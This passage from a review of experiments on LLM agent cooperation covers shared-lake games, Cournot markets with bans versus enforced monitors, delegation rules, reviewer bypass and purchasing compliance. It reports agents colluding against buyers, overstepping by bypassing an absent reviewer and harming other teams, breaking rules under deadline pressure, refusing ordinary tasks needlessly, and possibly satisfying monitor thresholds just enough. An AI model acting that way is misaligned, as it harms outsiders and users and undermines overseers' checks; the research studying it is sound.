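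Even rare punishments can noticeably reduce earnings. At Llama's level of contributions, agents would have earned about 51.2 tokens a round without punishment, but they earned 46.8. GPT-4o agents contributed five tokens less per round but earned more, 48.1, because they almost never punished. Like the participants in Warsaw, the Llama agents cooperated well but lost much of the benefit to punishment.

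The finding that reasoning makes models less cooperative hasn't held up as a general rule. In *CoopEval*, recent models defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning. In Rehm's experiment, reasoning raised survival on the smallest lake. It also seems to have helped with voted norms, since Gupta and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, needed only the vote to stabilise cooperation in most conditions. Depending on the game, reasoning may help an agent see either that free-riding benefits it now or that an empty lake will ruin it later.

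### Elected leaders and dictators

Faulkner and colleagues added elections to a shared lake whose fish stock regrows by a random amount. At the start of each of six rounds, candidates propose a fishing policy and the other agents vote. The winner's policy guides everyone's decisions but isn't binding, and only the elected leader sees the full record of catches. The researchers gave the candidates personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, and ran each set-up ten times with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

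Groups with elections caught 55% more fish and survived 129% longer than groups with no leader. They also caught 17% more and survived 35% longer than groups with a permanent leader. But the average for permanent leaders includes competitive ones, whose groups usually collapsed in the first round or two. With GPT-4o and honest agents, groups under a permanent leader who cared about the group caught 221 tons, compared with 179 for groups with elections. Elections therefore seem to help because voters can avoid a bad leader.

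Part of the gain over leaderless groups may come from differences other than elections. Leaderless groups had no policy to follow, and all their agents had neutral personalities. Groups with elections always included at least one candidate whom the researchers had instructed to value the group's welfare.

Elections also didn't prevent free-riding. In GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 tons a round and the altruistic one 4.7, while an equal sustainable share was about 6.25. The competitive candidate could still fish after losing an election. When the researchers allowed deception and most of the candidates were self-interested, GPT-4o groups survived 1.8 rounds on average, no longer than groups without a leader.

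Rehm tested a more extreme inequality by letting one agent enact any valid law on the smallest lake without a vote. Nobody starved in 6 of 40 runs, compared with 1 under majority rule, but the difference could be due to chance. Four of the six successes came from Qwen 3.5 122B. Dictators enacted an average of 3.3 laws per run, slightly fewer than the 3.7 enacted by majorities.

### How long cooperation lasted

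| What supported cooperation | Study | Runs per model in each condition | Longest possible run | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | *Cooperate or Collapse* | 5 for each resource | 12 rounds | greedy newcomer |
| Laws the agents wrote | Rehm | 5 | 12 rounds | shrinking lake |
| Optional sanctions | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 5 (1 for two models) | 15 rounds | none |
| Voted norms, imitation, punishment | Gupta and colleagues | 10 | 50 rounds | none |
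| Elected leaders | Faulkner and colleagues | 10 | 6 rounds | random regrowth |

These experiments test durability only briefly. Only Gupta and colleagues let groups continue beyond 15 rounds. Of their seven models, only DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the 50-round limit, and it did so on the fast-growing lake. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds there, a difference that would not have shown up in a 15-round study.

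The newcomer test in *Cooperate or Collapse* is closer to the case of a fourth company joining the processor pool. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months. A fifth then joined, knowing nothing of the group's history and told to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5, and the average catch fell by nearly half. In some runs the original members talked the newcomer into taking less, but discussion alone was an unreliable defence.

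A penalty that repairs the damage seems to work better. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a single greedy outsider emptied the lake of fish within two or three rounds despite social pressure. Letting the group vote to immediately return an offender's catch to the lake improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families, with eight runs. Expelling the outsider or returning the fish later was less effective.

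The lake's arithmetic may explain why. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and an outsider takes 50. Only 10 tons remain, and they grow to 20. If the group returns the 50 tons immediately, 60 tons remain and the lake is full again the next month. If it returns them a month late, the lake has 70 tons. If it only expels the outsider, the four remaining members have 20 tons to share and must nearly stop fishing. Unlike the fines in the human experiments, which vanished from the game, the penalty here restored what the group had lost.

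Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. Unlike the vote to return its catch, this depends on the outsider's willingness to listen. None of these experiments replaced members one by one under the same rules, as would happen in the processor pool if each company upgraded its agent in turn.

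## Market experiments comparing written rules with enforced rules

Two agents that sell competing products face a social dilemma. If both limit output, prices stay high and both earn more, but each would earn still more by expanding while the other holds back. Economists model this with a Cournot market, in which companies choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues published a paper that used such a market to compare a written ban on collusion with enforcement. It is a companion to the paper that proposed governance graphs.

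### How two agents divide a market

The market has two companies and two products, A and B. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. One company can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs.

If each company considers only its own profit, it makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33, and each company earns 1,444 a round. If each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and nothing else, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. But a company that also sells 20 units in its rival's market earns 2,000 and cuts the rival's profit to 1,200. If both do this, each earns 1,400. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with dividing the market as the cooperative choice.

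In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents act for competing companies. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and kept notes for later rounds. When the companies' costs differed, the agents divided the market in all ten reported runs without being told to.

### No rule, a ban, and a public rule graph

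Pierucci and colleagues tested three small, fast models: GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime. The researchers always prompted the agents to maximise long-run profit.

One regime added no further rules. Another added a written constitution that banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. The constitution warned agents that somebody might monitor their decisions, but agents that ignored it faced no consequences.

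The third regime used enforcement, with one program checking the public market data each round for signs of collusion, such as one company dominating a product or concentrating on a single product. A second program applied penalties from a published list. An offender first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a temporary suspension from the market. Warnings expired, and two consecutive rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Every round, each agent received a notice with its own status, its rival's status, any fines it had paid and advice on how to recover.

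The software changed what an agent produced only during a suspension, so at other times an agent could keep dividing the market and pay the fines. As with the scheduler's fines, the chance of detection times the fine must at least equal the gain from the breach. Full division gains each company about 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which is enough if the monitor detects the division at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, a detection rate of 20% is enough.

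### Results over 90 runs

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average share of a company's output in its main product | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| Combined profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The shares in the fourth row follow from the paper's measure of specialisation. Enforcement brought the share almost back to the 64% expected under competition. A run typically counted as severe if a company put more than about 84% of its output into one product.

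Enforcement lowered the mean score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule, and by 1.21 compared with the ban. It lowered the score in all six pairings. Treating each pairing as a single observation gives p = 0.031, the smallest value this test can produce with six pairings. The ban lowered the score in four pairings and raised it in two, including GPT-5 Mini playing against itself, where the score worsened from 2.93 to 3.60.

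Enforcement worked mostly by correcting agents after they broke the rules. At least one company was sanctioned in 81 of the 90 runs, and companies received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions overall. That is nearly five fines per run, so the agents hadn't simply learned to comply. They earned only 30 credits, although they could also regain good standing in other ways.

### Why the ban had so little effect

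The ban's wording stayed the same in every round, while the evidence about which strategies were profitable kept growing. Each prompt showed up to 30 rounds of profits, along with the agent's own notes on which strategies had worked. An agent that had written "specialising in A is profitable" would see that note again in the next round, alongside an instruction to maximise profit. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that prohibitions don't reliably constrain agents under this kind of pressure. But they report outcomes for whole runs, so their results can't show whether the ban became less effective over time or had little effect from the start.

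The ban was also hard to apply. Agents had to maximise their own profit without specialising in one product and ceding the other to the competitor, but even a fully competitive company makes nearly two-thirds of its output in its cheaper product. The agents had no way of knowing how much specialisation was acceptable. The notices helped by giving a company under review or penalty its count of clean rounds and advice to diversify.

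The fines made division less profitable, and the notices gave agents instructions for responding. Pierucci and colleagues varied the size of the fines and the timing of credits in pilot runs but don't report the results, so it isn't clear how much each part contributed. They also used pilots to choose enforcement settings that reduced severe division, but they don't describe a similar search for a better-worded ban. The final comparison may therefore be somewhat unfair to written rules.

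### Warnings and fines in pricing experiments

Damages can apparently reduce collusion even when pricing agents are never told about them. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds and scored the results on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price. The average was 0.57 without regulation and 0.24 when the agents were warned that the market was monitored. It fell to 0.08 under damages that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, although the agents saw only their reduced profits. Each average comes from just seven runs, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.08 could be partly chance.

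Changing how the prompt described the goal had a larger effect than either remedy. The high prices came from agents told not to "take actions which undermine profitability". When the prompt instead encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, the unregulated average was −0.17, slightly below the competitive price. Written instructions can therefore have a large effect when they change how an agent pursues profit.

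Fines don't always work either. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acting as a warden decided the fines, and the sellers' excess profit fell only from 0.44 to 0.39 on a similar scale, a change well within the margin of error. The warden's discretion may explain the difference from the Cournot result, but the sellers also ran on a much smaller model and played a different game.

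Telling these small-model sellers to avoid collusion reduced their excess profit to 0.19 but raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. The agents set prices so high that they lost sales, leaving both sellers and buyers worse off. Anyone who measured only profits would have thought the instruction had worked. Similar instructions reportedly worked better with GPT-5.4.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), by contrast, an explicit instruction against collusion stopped the sellers from colluding, but they also gave up nearly all their profit. Prices fell to about 1.04, 29% below the competitive level and barely above the cost of production. The paper also notes that companies may have no incentive to give their agents such an instruction, and that regulators may be unable to check whether they have.

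These results and Abdullah X's delegation study, in which a written constitution prevented violations, make it hard to claim that written rules never bind agents. Their effect varies with the model, the wording and what the agent stands to gain by ignoring them. In all of these experiments, the researchers imposed the rules and the agents promised each other nothing, so none of them tested a covenant.

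### Costs and errors the Cournot study didn't measure

Pierucci and colleagues don't report what the monitoring cost. Combined profits were about 13,000 lower per run under enforcement than with no rule, but the study doesn't show how much of that difference came from fines and how much from companies producing different amounts.

The researchers set the monitor's thresholds to avoid false accusations, but they give no error rate. Only nine runs had no sanctions, while 43 ended with mild market division, so at least 34 of those mild runs included a sanction. The sanction may have stopped companies from dividing the market in some of these runs and punished companies that were already competing in others. Running the monitor on two simple programs that always play the competitive strategy would show how often it makes that mistake.

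The study also didn't test what happens when the monitor fails, since it always ran and had accurate data. The monitor measured the same kinds of concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to score the results, so agents that learned to satisfy it would also look good in the results. For example, one condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index of at most 0.65, which a company can meet while selling 77% of a product. The average index under enforcement works out to about 0.63. This may be a coincidence, or agents may have diversified just enough to satisfy the rule. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

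### AgentCity has a plan but no results

Ruan and Zhang plan a larger comparison of prompts and enforced contracts but have no results yet. In the April 2026 version of *AgentCity*, they describe their experiments as still in progress and all their claims as hypotheses. Their pilots with five agents tested only whether the design was feasible.

They plan to have 200 agents share a pool of resources and complete joint projects over 200 rounds, with ten runs of each of four set-ups:

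- no rules
- norms stated in prompts
- contracts that agents write and vote on, and that software enforces
- the same contracts with financial incentives and simulated human judges

Halfway through, 15 hostile agents join, 20 agents with high reputations leave, and one finished project is marked as a failure. These changes would be a much harder test of durability than adding a single greedy newcomer at the lake.

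Ruan and Zhang predict that agents will comply more under enforced contracts than under prompts. Even if they do, the reason may be unclear, because the contracts also give agents a formal way to make their own rules. Software that makes some breaches impossible will also raise compliance, even if agents attempt just as many. With ten runs per set-up, the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so it could miss an effect as large as the one in the Cournot study.

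The plan measures overhead as the share of rounds that governance delays, which Ruan and Zhang expect to fall from more than 8% in the early rounds to less than 3% in the last ones. They estimate that under their default settings the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the settings to keep it solvent.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

In these markets, cooperation between the agents harms buyers. If the two Cournot companies divide the market completely and charge the monopoly price, they gain a combined 711 a round, while buyers lose 889. This would count as perfect cooperation on a scale like *CoopEval*'s, which includes only the players' payoffs.

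The sellers also seem to cooperate because they expect retaliation, the same reason partners in a repeated game keep a covenant. In Garra's experiment, agents wrote about avoiding a price war more often when their prompts led to high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, whose design Garra copied, tested whether such thoughts affect prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and the agent then charged more. Researchers have also reported collusion among language-model agents in auctions, according to *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026).

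Durable cooperation of this kind hurts buyers. When Garra added a third seller that chose random prices around the old competitive level, the two original sellers' average price fell below the new competitive benchmark in all 14 runs. A covenant that broke down so easily when a newcomer arrived would not be durable, but here the breakdown saved buyers money. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language-model collusion kept the same participants throughout each run, and it examines whether established collusion survives when a partner is replaced.

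Dividing a market doesn't always hurt buyers, however. Lin and colleagues' agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both companies do this, each product sells for 57.50, which is less than the competitive price of 63.33. Pierucci and colleagues don't report prices or how many rounds a run lasted, and their profit figures don't show whether buyers lost. Without any rule, the two companies earned as much per run as they would have in about 28 rounds of competition. If a run lasted 50 rounds, as in Lin and colleagues' study, the companies earned much less than they would have by competing. The fall in severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% is therefore good evidence that enforcement changed how agents divided production, but not that it helped buyers.

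Outsiders' gains and losses have to be measured directly, because agents' explanations may not reveal them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* altered a model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less collusive. Excess profit ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but another model that read the agents' reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout.

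The same applies to the processor pool. Suppose its three agents also promise not to bid against each other when the supplier auctions spare hours. They could keep that promise for years and save their owners money, but at the supplier's expense.

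## Delegated work: compliance, refusals and lost value

A written ban did little to stop the Cournot agents from dividing their market, but the written constitution in Abdullah X's study of delegated work prevented every violation in the main experiment. Agents under that constitution also earned fewer points than agents under any other regime, including those with no rules. Judging by the figures, they appear to have kept to the rules because of a single sentence in the constitution rather than by refusing work.

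### One restricted file and three routes

The agent in this study works for an organisation called Alpha and holds a restricted file for a task that needs a specialist. Alpha has its own specialist, but a second organisation, Beta, has a better one. The agent can use Alpha's specialist, ask for approval to send the file to Beta, or send it to Beta without asking, which the rule forbids. In some cases it may also remove the sensitive contents and send the file. It has up to six actions and can refuse the task.

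Abdullah X cut the value of internal work to raise the temptation to break the rule. Internal work was worth 10, 8, 5 and 2 points at the four levels of temptation. Approved work at Beta was always worth 9 points, and unapproved work 10.

The main experiment combined these levels with six business settings, such as law and procurement, and four kinds of scenario to make 96 cases. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2 on every case under six regimes, for 384 episodes per regime. Four smaller experiments bring the total to 5,280 episodes.

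Of the six regimes, one had no institution and three relied on text alone: a short rule, a detailed constitution, and the same constitution with the file's original permission added. The other two used software guards that blocked forbidden actions and let the agent try something else. One guard checked each action against the file's original permission, and the other used a less reliable record.

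| Regime | Realised violations | Compliant completions | Neither (of 384) | Mean utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | 12.0% | 86.5% | 6 | 7.51 |
| Short rule | 7.0% | 90.9% | 8 | 7.37 |
| Written constitution | 0% | 95.1% | 19 | 6.24 |
| Detailed rule plus original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% | 18 | 6.76 |
| Guard using a less reliable record | 5.7% | 93.2% | 4 | 7.08 |
| Guard using the original permission | 0% | 95.6% | 17 | 6.78 |

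Without an institution, agents never broke the rule at the lowest level of temptation but did so in 20.8% of episodes at the highest. Under the constitution, agents never even tried to break the rule. Under the stronger guard, agents recovered in 44 of the 51 blocked episodes because a block returned control to them instead of ending the task. The weaker guard let through 22 violations because its record of permissions was sometimes unreliable.

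The constitution's perfect score probably overstates its effectiveness a little. Zero violations in 384 episodes are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. When Abdullah X reworded the tasks, 1.7% of episodes under the constitution ended in a violation, compared with none under the stronger guard. Still, the constitution also worked on larger models. In difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B broke the rule 40.3% of the time without an institution, but never under the constitution, where they also completed every task.

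### Where the points went

At the highest level of temptation, internal work earns 2 points, approved work at Beta earns 9 and the forbidden route earns 10. Asking for approval subtracts only 0.03 points, so an agent that intends to obey the rule should ask. But the constitution included the instruction, "If a compliant internal route is available, use it." Approval came up only in the instructions for tasks that required an external route. An agent that followed these instructions literally would choose internal work and earn 2 points.

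Always using the internal route would earn an average of (10 + 8 + 5 + 2)/4 = 6.25 points across the four levels, and the agents averaged 6.24. This suggests that the wording caused most of the loss, although averages can't prove which route the agents took. Abdullah X doesn't make this comparison.

Refusals can explain less of it. In 19 episodes under the constitution, the agent neither broke the rule nor finished the task. Even if all 19 were needless refusals of work worth 10 points, they would account for only 0.5 of the 1.27 points by which the constitution fell short of no institution. The stronger guard left almost as many tasks unfinished, yet agents under it earned 0.54 points more. (The match between 6.25 and 6.24 is partly a coincidence. If unfinished tasks earned nothing, the finished ones must have averaged about 6.6, so agents sometimes took a better-paid route.)

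A better instruction might have avoided the loss. Suppose the constitution had told agents to use the internal route when it yielded at least 9 points and otherwise to ask for approval. If they always received approval, they would have averaged about 9.2 points, well above the 7.51 of agents with no institution. A covenant for the processor pool could have the same flaw as the original instruction. If it told each agent to use its own reserved hours whenever it had any, the hospital's agent might delay an urgent job until its Friday slot instead of asking the freight agent for an hour today.

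The point totals depend on payoffs and deductions that Abdullah X chose, so the study's main measure of usefulness is compliant completion. The deductions never exceed 0.03 per action, so the routes' payoffs account for nearly all of the difference in totals. Only the delegating agent made decisions, because the software marked the task complete as soon as that agent passed it to a suitable specialist.

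### Four agents sharing computing power

A separate test in the same study did involve four agents that made their own decisions, and it closely resembles a single week in the processor pool. The agents shared 100 units of computing power. Each could see what all four tasks needed and were worth, and made one request. If the requests exceeded 100 units in total, the software reduced them all proportionally.

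In some versions, the software also cut any request above 30 units to 30. It enforced the cap the same way whether or not the agents knew the number, but knowing it changed what they asked for, and a few apparently treated the limit as an entitlement. Among agents that needed less than 30 units, those told to maximise their own payoff never requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden, but did so in 7 of 256 decisions when it was visible. For agents told to maximise the group's welfare, the count rose from 2 to 16.

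A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both counts to zero. The instruction is almost the same as the promise in the processor pool, except that the researcher imposed it and the agents promised each other nothing.

One result is evidence against the idea that agents with a common goal need fewer rules. With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents achieved an efficiency of 0.997 when each pursued its own payoff, but only 0.825 when each pursued the group's welfare. Some wrote that serving the group justified requesting enough to meet the whole group's demand. Suppose four agents share a supply of 100 units and need 25 each, but one requests 100 while the others request 25. The requests total 175, so the software gives that agent about 57 units and the others about 14 each.

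Abdullah X noticed this effect only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis to test. The instruction to request only what was needed, combined with the visible cap, stopped the excess requests and raised efficiency to 0.930. The hidden cap alone raised it to 0.958, and a price that rose with congestion raised it to 0.968. At least for this model, the written norm corrected behaviour but was less efficient than either alternative.

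### When the reviewer is missing

Rules about who may do what can also prevent useful cooperation. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) put two copies of a model to work in a shared code repository. One copy, the requester, needed changes to files that the other owned. It was supposed to send these changes to a reviewer, who would reject any that harmed other teams. After two tasks, the reviewer stopped responding. The owner could still edit its own files, so it could make the changes as a favour to the requester and bypass the review. Nobody told it to do this or rewarded it for doing so.

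In one example, the requester needs to load 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits every team to 100. The owner can raise the shared limit, which may break other teams' services, or add a separate setting for the requester, which is safe.

Across four recent models, owners did favours on 47% of tasks. On tasks that contained a trap like the one in the example, 44% of the favours harmed an absent team, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always found the safe alternative, and at most 1.4% of its favours on these tasks caused harm. In an adaptation of the test to real software projects, owners did favours on 70% of tasks, but the adaptation didn't measure harm to other teams.

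The researchers then gave GPT-6-Luna agents written rules, with 20 runs of 12 tasks for each set of rules.

| Written rule | Tasks with a favour | Requester's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No additional rule | 86% | 86% |
| Send requests only to the reviewer | 61% | 61% |
| Edit only what your own task requires | 0% | 0% |

The first rule stopped requesters from asking owners directly, but owners still saw the messages to the reviewer and volunteered favours. Owners did fewer favours, but these were just as likely to cause harm. The second rule ended the favours, which also ended all of the requester's work, although owners still completed their own tasks. The second rule made the agents safer by making them less useful, as one of the rival hypotheses predicts.

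The missing reviewer caused this loss as much as the rule did, because the requesters had no permitted way to finish. The remedy is to keep the reviewer available. In a separate comparison, doing so throughout eliminated favours and raised the requester's success from 54% to 93%.

When no reviewer is available, telling agents the consequences of their actions seems to work better than a penalty. On tasks that all contained traps, a penalty for harming other teams cut the share of tasks with a harmful favour from about 34% to 17%, but the requester's success fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling agents afterwards which edits had broken other teams' tests cut harmful favours almost as much, to about 18%, and the requester's success rose to 83.5%. A covenant could do the same by reporting to each member how its choices had affected the others.

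Agents also helped less when they were busy. Limiting the owner to four turns per task instead of 15 cut favours from 86% of tasks to none. With an instruction to help when possible, GPT-6-Luna as the owner did favours in 87% of tasks within the same four turns. This is the closest Choudhury and colleagues come to testing a duty that one agent owes another. But only the owner received the instruction, so the duty was not mutual, and the owner had not promised to help.

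### Limits on persuasion in an 80-agent network

Stricter rules reduced cooperation in de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation. Each of the 80 agents cooperates with a probability set by a formula, not a language model, and that probability rises with the agent's exposure to persuasive messages. The language model Llama 3.3 70B drafts influence campaigns, the researchers add manipulative alternatives, and software chooses one campaign every ten steps.

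With no rules, the software chose a fear-based campaign all ten times, and 87% of agents cooperated. The researchers' "constitution" is a form of enforcement, because software rejects campaigns that are frightening, exaggerated, misleading or too intense. It then favours gentler campaigns and limits how strongly they affect the agents. With the constitution, 77% cooperated.

De Curtò and de Zarzà consider this an improvement because the cooperation rate multiplied by scores for autonomy, integrity and fairness rises from 0.645 to 0.741. The gain depends on which scores they include, since multiplying cooperation by autonomy alone gives 0.757 without rules and 0.758 with them. Rejecting the worst campaigns, without the later steps, kept cooperation at 80% and scored 0.733, so the later steps lowered cooperation by 3 percentage points and barely improved the score.

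The simulation shows that the ranking of two institutions can reverse when the measure of success changes, so the members of the processor pool would have to decide beforehand what counts as success. It can't show how AI agents respond to manipulation, because its equations specify that exposure raises cooperation and reduces autonomy.

### Buying toner against the rules

Written rules can hold in ordinary conditions and fail under pressure from a user. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* with 12 models acting as purchasing assistants, each choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. Each model's instructions included a regulation about suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800, offered better quality and took two days.

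When the instructions plainly stated that the law required certified suppliers, 10 of the 12 models always complied, even though certification nearly doubled the price. Mentioning a $2,400 fine and a small chance of an audit made several of them less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, while five models stayed at 100%.

Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a fine of that size with an unlikely audit is too small to deter an agent that cares only about money. But if the models had been making that calculation from the start, they would have bought the cheap toner when the instructions mentioned no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, in which fining parents for late pickups led to more late pickups, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. A small published penalty could weaken a covenant in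 the same way, if agents treat it as the price of breaking a rule they would otherwise have felt obliged to follow.

In an earlier version of the paper, however, Okamoto and colleagues found that news of another company being fined raised compliance from 8% to 92% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12% to 80% for Gemini 3 Flash. That test paired the small fine with a neutral statement that a regulation existed. In the processor pool, a record of actual suspensions may therefore deter overuse better than a list of possible ones.

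Deadlines reduced compliance the most. With the same neutral wording and small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when the employee said the order was urgent. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Compliance rose to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash but did not exceed 45% for any other model.

These figures are hard to interpret as rates of lawbreaking because some of the study's prompts said that certification wasn't mandatory, so choosing an uncertified supplier didn't always break a rule. The compliance rates also leave out replies in which the model chose no supplier. An agent that answered an urgent request by asking the legal department for guidance wouldn't be counted, although that may have been the best response.

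The agents rarely hid their violations. In the latest version of the paper, 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation. A reviewer who read the explanations could therefore catch most violations but would miss the other 4%. Some of the most compliant models had the highest rates of silent violations.

### How often agents refuse needlessly

In the delegation study, the constitution could have caused at most 19 needless refusals, because only 19 tasks went unfinished. These were 4.9% of the total, compared with 1.6% when there was no institution, and some may have gone unfinished because agents made mistakes or ran out of actions. Compliant completions rose from 332 without an institution to 365 with the constitution, so the constitution prevented far more violations than it could have caused refusals. At least in this experiment, agents did not achieve compliance mainly by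 refusing work.

*The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) counts needless refusals by giving seven models ordinary tasks they should accept. Six refused less than 1% of the tasks, while the small Gemma4-4B refused 15.7%. After the researchers inserted 20 examples of earlier refusals into the conversation, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of ordinary tasks and Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.8%, but Qwen3-30B still refused less than 1%.

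In a lasting covenant, some of the pool's agents might start declining reasonable requests if they read a shared log full of declined ones. The experiment used invented refusals in a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether the effect would spread between agents. It still gives owners a reason to track refusals over time.

Counting only explicit refusals can miss much of the problem. In Choudhury and colleagues' main experiment, owners who were asked for a favour explicitly refused on 0 to 4% of tasks and did nothing on 14 to 56%, depending on the model and set-up. They sometimes endorsed a change without making it. Declining to bypass review was the correct choice there, but silently failing to act on a legitimate request would be a needless refusal.

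A good test also has to include cases where the agent should stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other it should refuse or ask for clarification, perhaps because two records give conflicting dates for the same document. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

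The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly handled 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 models correctly handled fewer than half. The combined score doesn't separate needless refusals from reckless actions, because a model that makes either error gets no credit for the pair. Some agents made both errors by taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, before declining to continue.

Under pressure, carelessness about rules can be a much larger problem than excessive caution. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tested agents on tasks with detailed procedural rules. When the researchers combined several kinds of pressure, GPT-4o completed 96.8% of its tasks but complied with the rules in only 38.5%, so someone who measured only finished work would have rated it very highly.

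### Why written rules work in one study and fail in another

The delegation constitution and the Cournot ban differed in clarity, incentives, length of play and the models involved. No experiment has varied all of these separately, but comparisons within individual studies provide some clues.

Clarity is the best-supported explanation. The constitution named a specific act, so an agent could tell whether it was about to commit it. The Cournot ban set no limit on specialisation, so agents had no such test. In the delegation study, agents committed violations in 7.0% of episodes under the short rule and in none under the constitution, with the same models, tasks and temptations. The constitution also specified what agents should do instead, which may explain part of the difference.

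Wording made a large difference in the purchasing study too. When no fine was mentioned, replacing the direct command with the neutral statement cut compliance from 100% to 60% for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 83% to 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash. Qwen 3.5 Flash complied every time with either wording.

Even with a clear rule, an agent needs to see the facts that determine whether an action breaks it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe agents that break company policy through seemingly legitimate actions because they can't see the facts that make those actions violations.

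Incentives are harder to compare. An agent in the delegation study that asked for approval gave up only one point in ten by obeying. A Cournot company that competed instead of dividing the market gave up about a fifth of its profit. But agents sometimes follow a written rule even when they could gain much more by breaking it. Agents under the delegation constitution apparently accepted 2 points when they could have had 10, and most of the purchasing models obeyed a plain command to pay nearly twice as much.

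Rules seem most likely to fail when no permitted action can achieve the goal. In one simulation in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), all eight models followed the trading rules until the researchers raised the target beyond what a permitted trade could achieve. The average violation rate then rose to 87.5%. The urgent toner orders may have been similar, because no certified supplier could deliver in less than seven days. A covenant should therefore specify what members should do when they can't both keep it and finish their work, such as asking for more time or more hours.

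Delegation episodes averaged about 1.6 model calls, while the Cournot agents saw up to 30 rounds of past profits, but the number of rounds alone explains less than one might expect. The purchasing agents broke rules in a single reply, and trading agents whose target never rose complied throughout. What the Cournot agents learned from past profits may matter more than the number of rounds. Running the market again with those profits hidden would help show how much it matters.

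The delegation and Cournot studies had no models in common, so differences between models may also contribute. Across all the purchasing tests, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance.

Neither written rules nor outside controls are likely to work better for every model. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents questions that their search results couldn't answer. Two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 32% of the time when the researchers added a written instruction, and 84% when the search tool itself refused to return results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined more often with the instruction (17%) than with the tool's refusal (3%). The agents had no profit to gain by answering, so the test provides little evidence about how they respond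 to temptation.

A fairer test of written rules in the Cournot market would give the agents a numerical limit. For example, the ban could limit each company to making 70% of its output in one product, slightly above the 64% expected under competition, with no fines. If severe market division then fell sharply, the original ban probably failed because it was vague. If the companies still divided the market, the profit from doing so would be the more likely cause.

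## Measurements of duplicated work and breakdown in multi-agent systems

Coordination adds overhead for teams of agents, with or without a covenant. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups. The teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns (rounds of reasoning and response), and on average they did no better. None of these teams had a covenant, so any overhead from a covenant would be in addition to these extra turns.

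### One agent against four kinds of team

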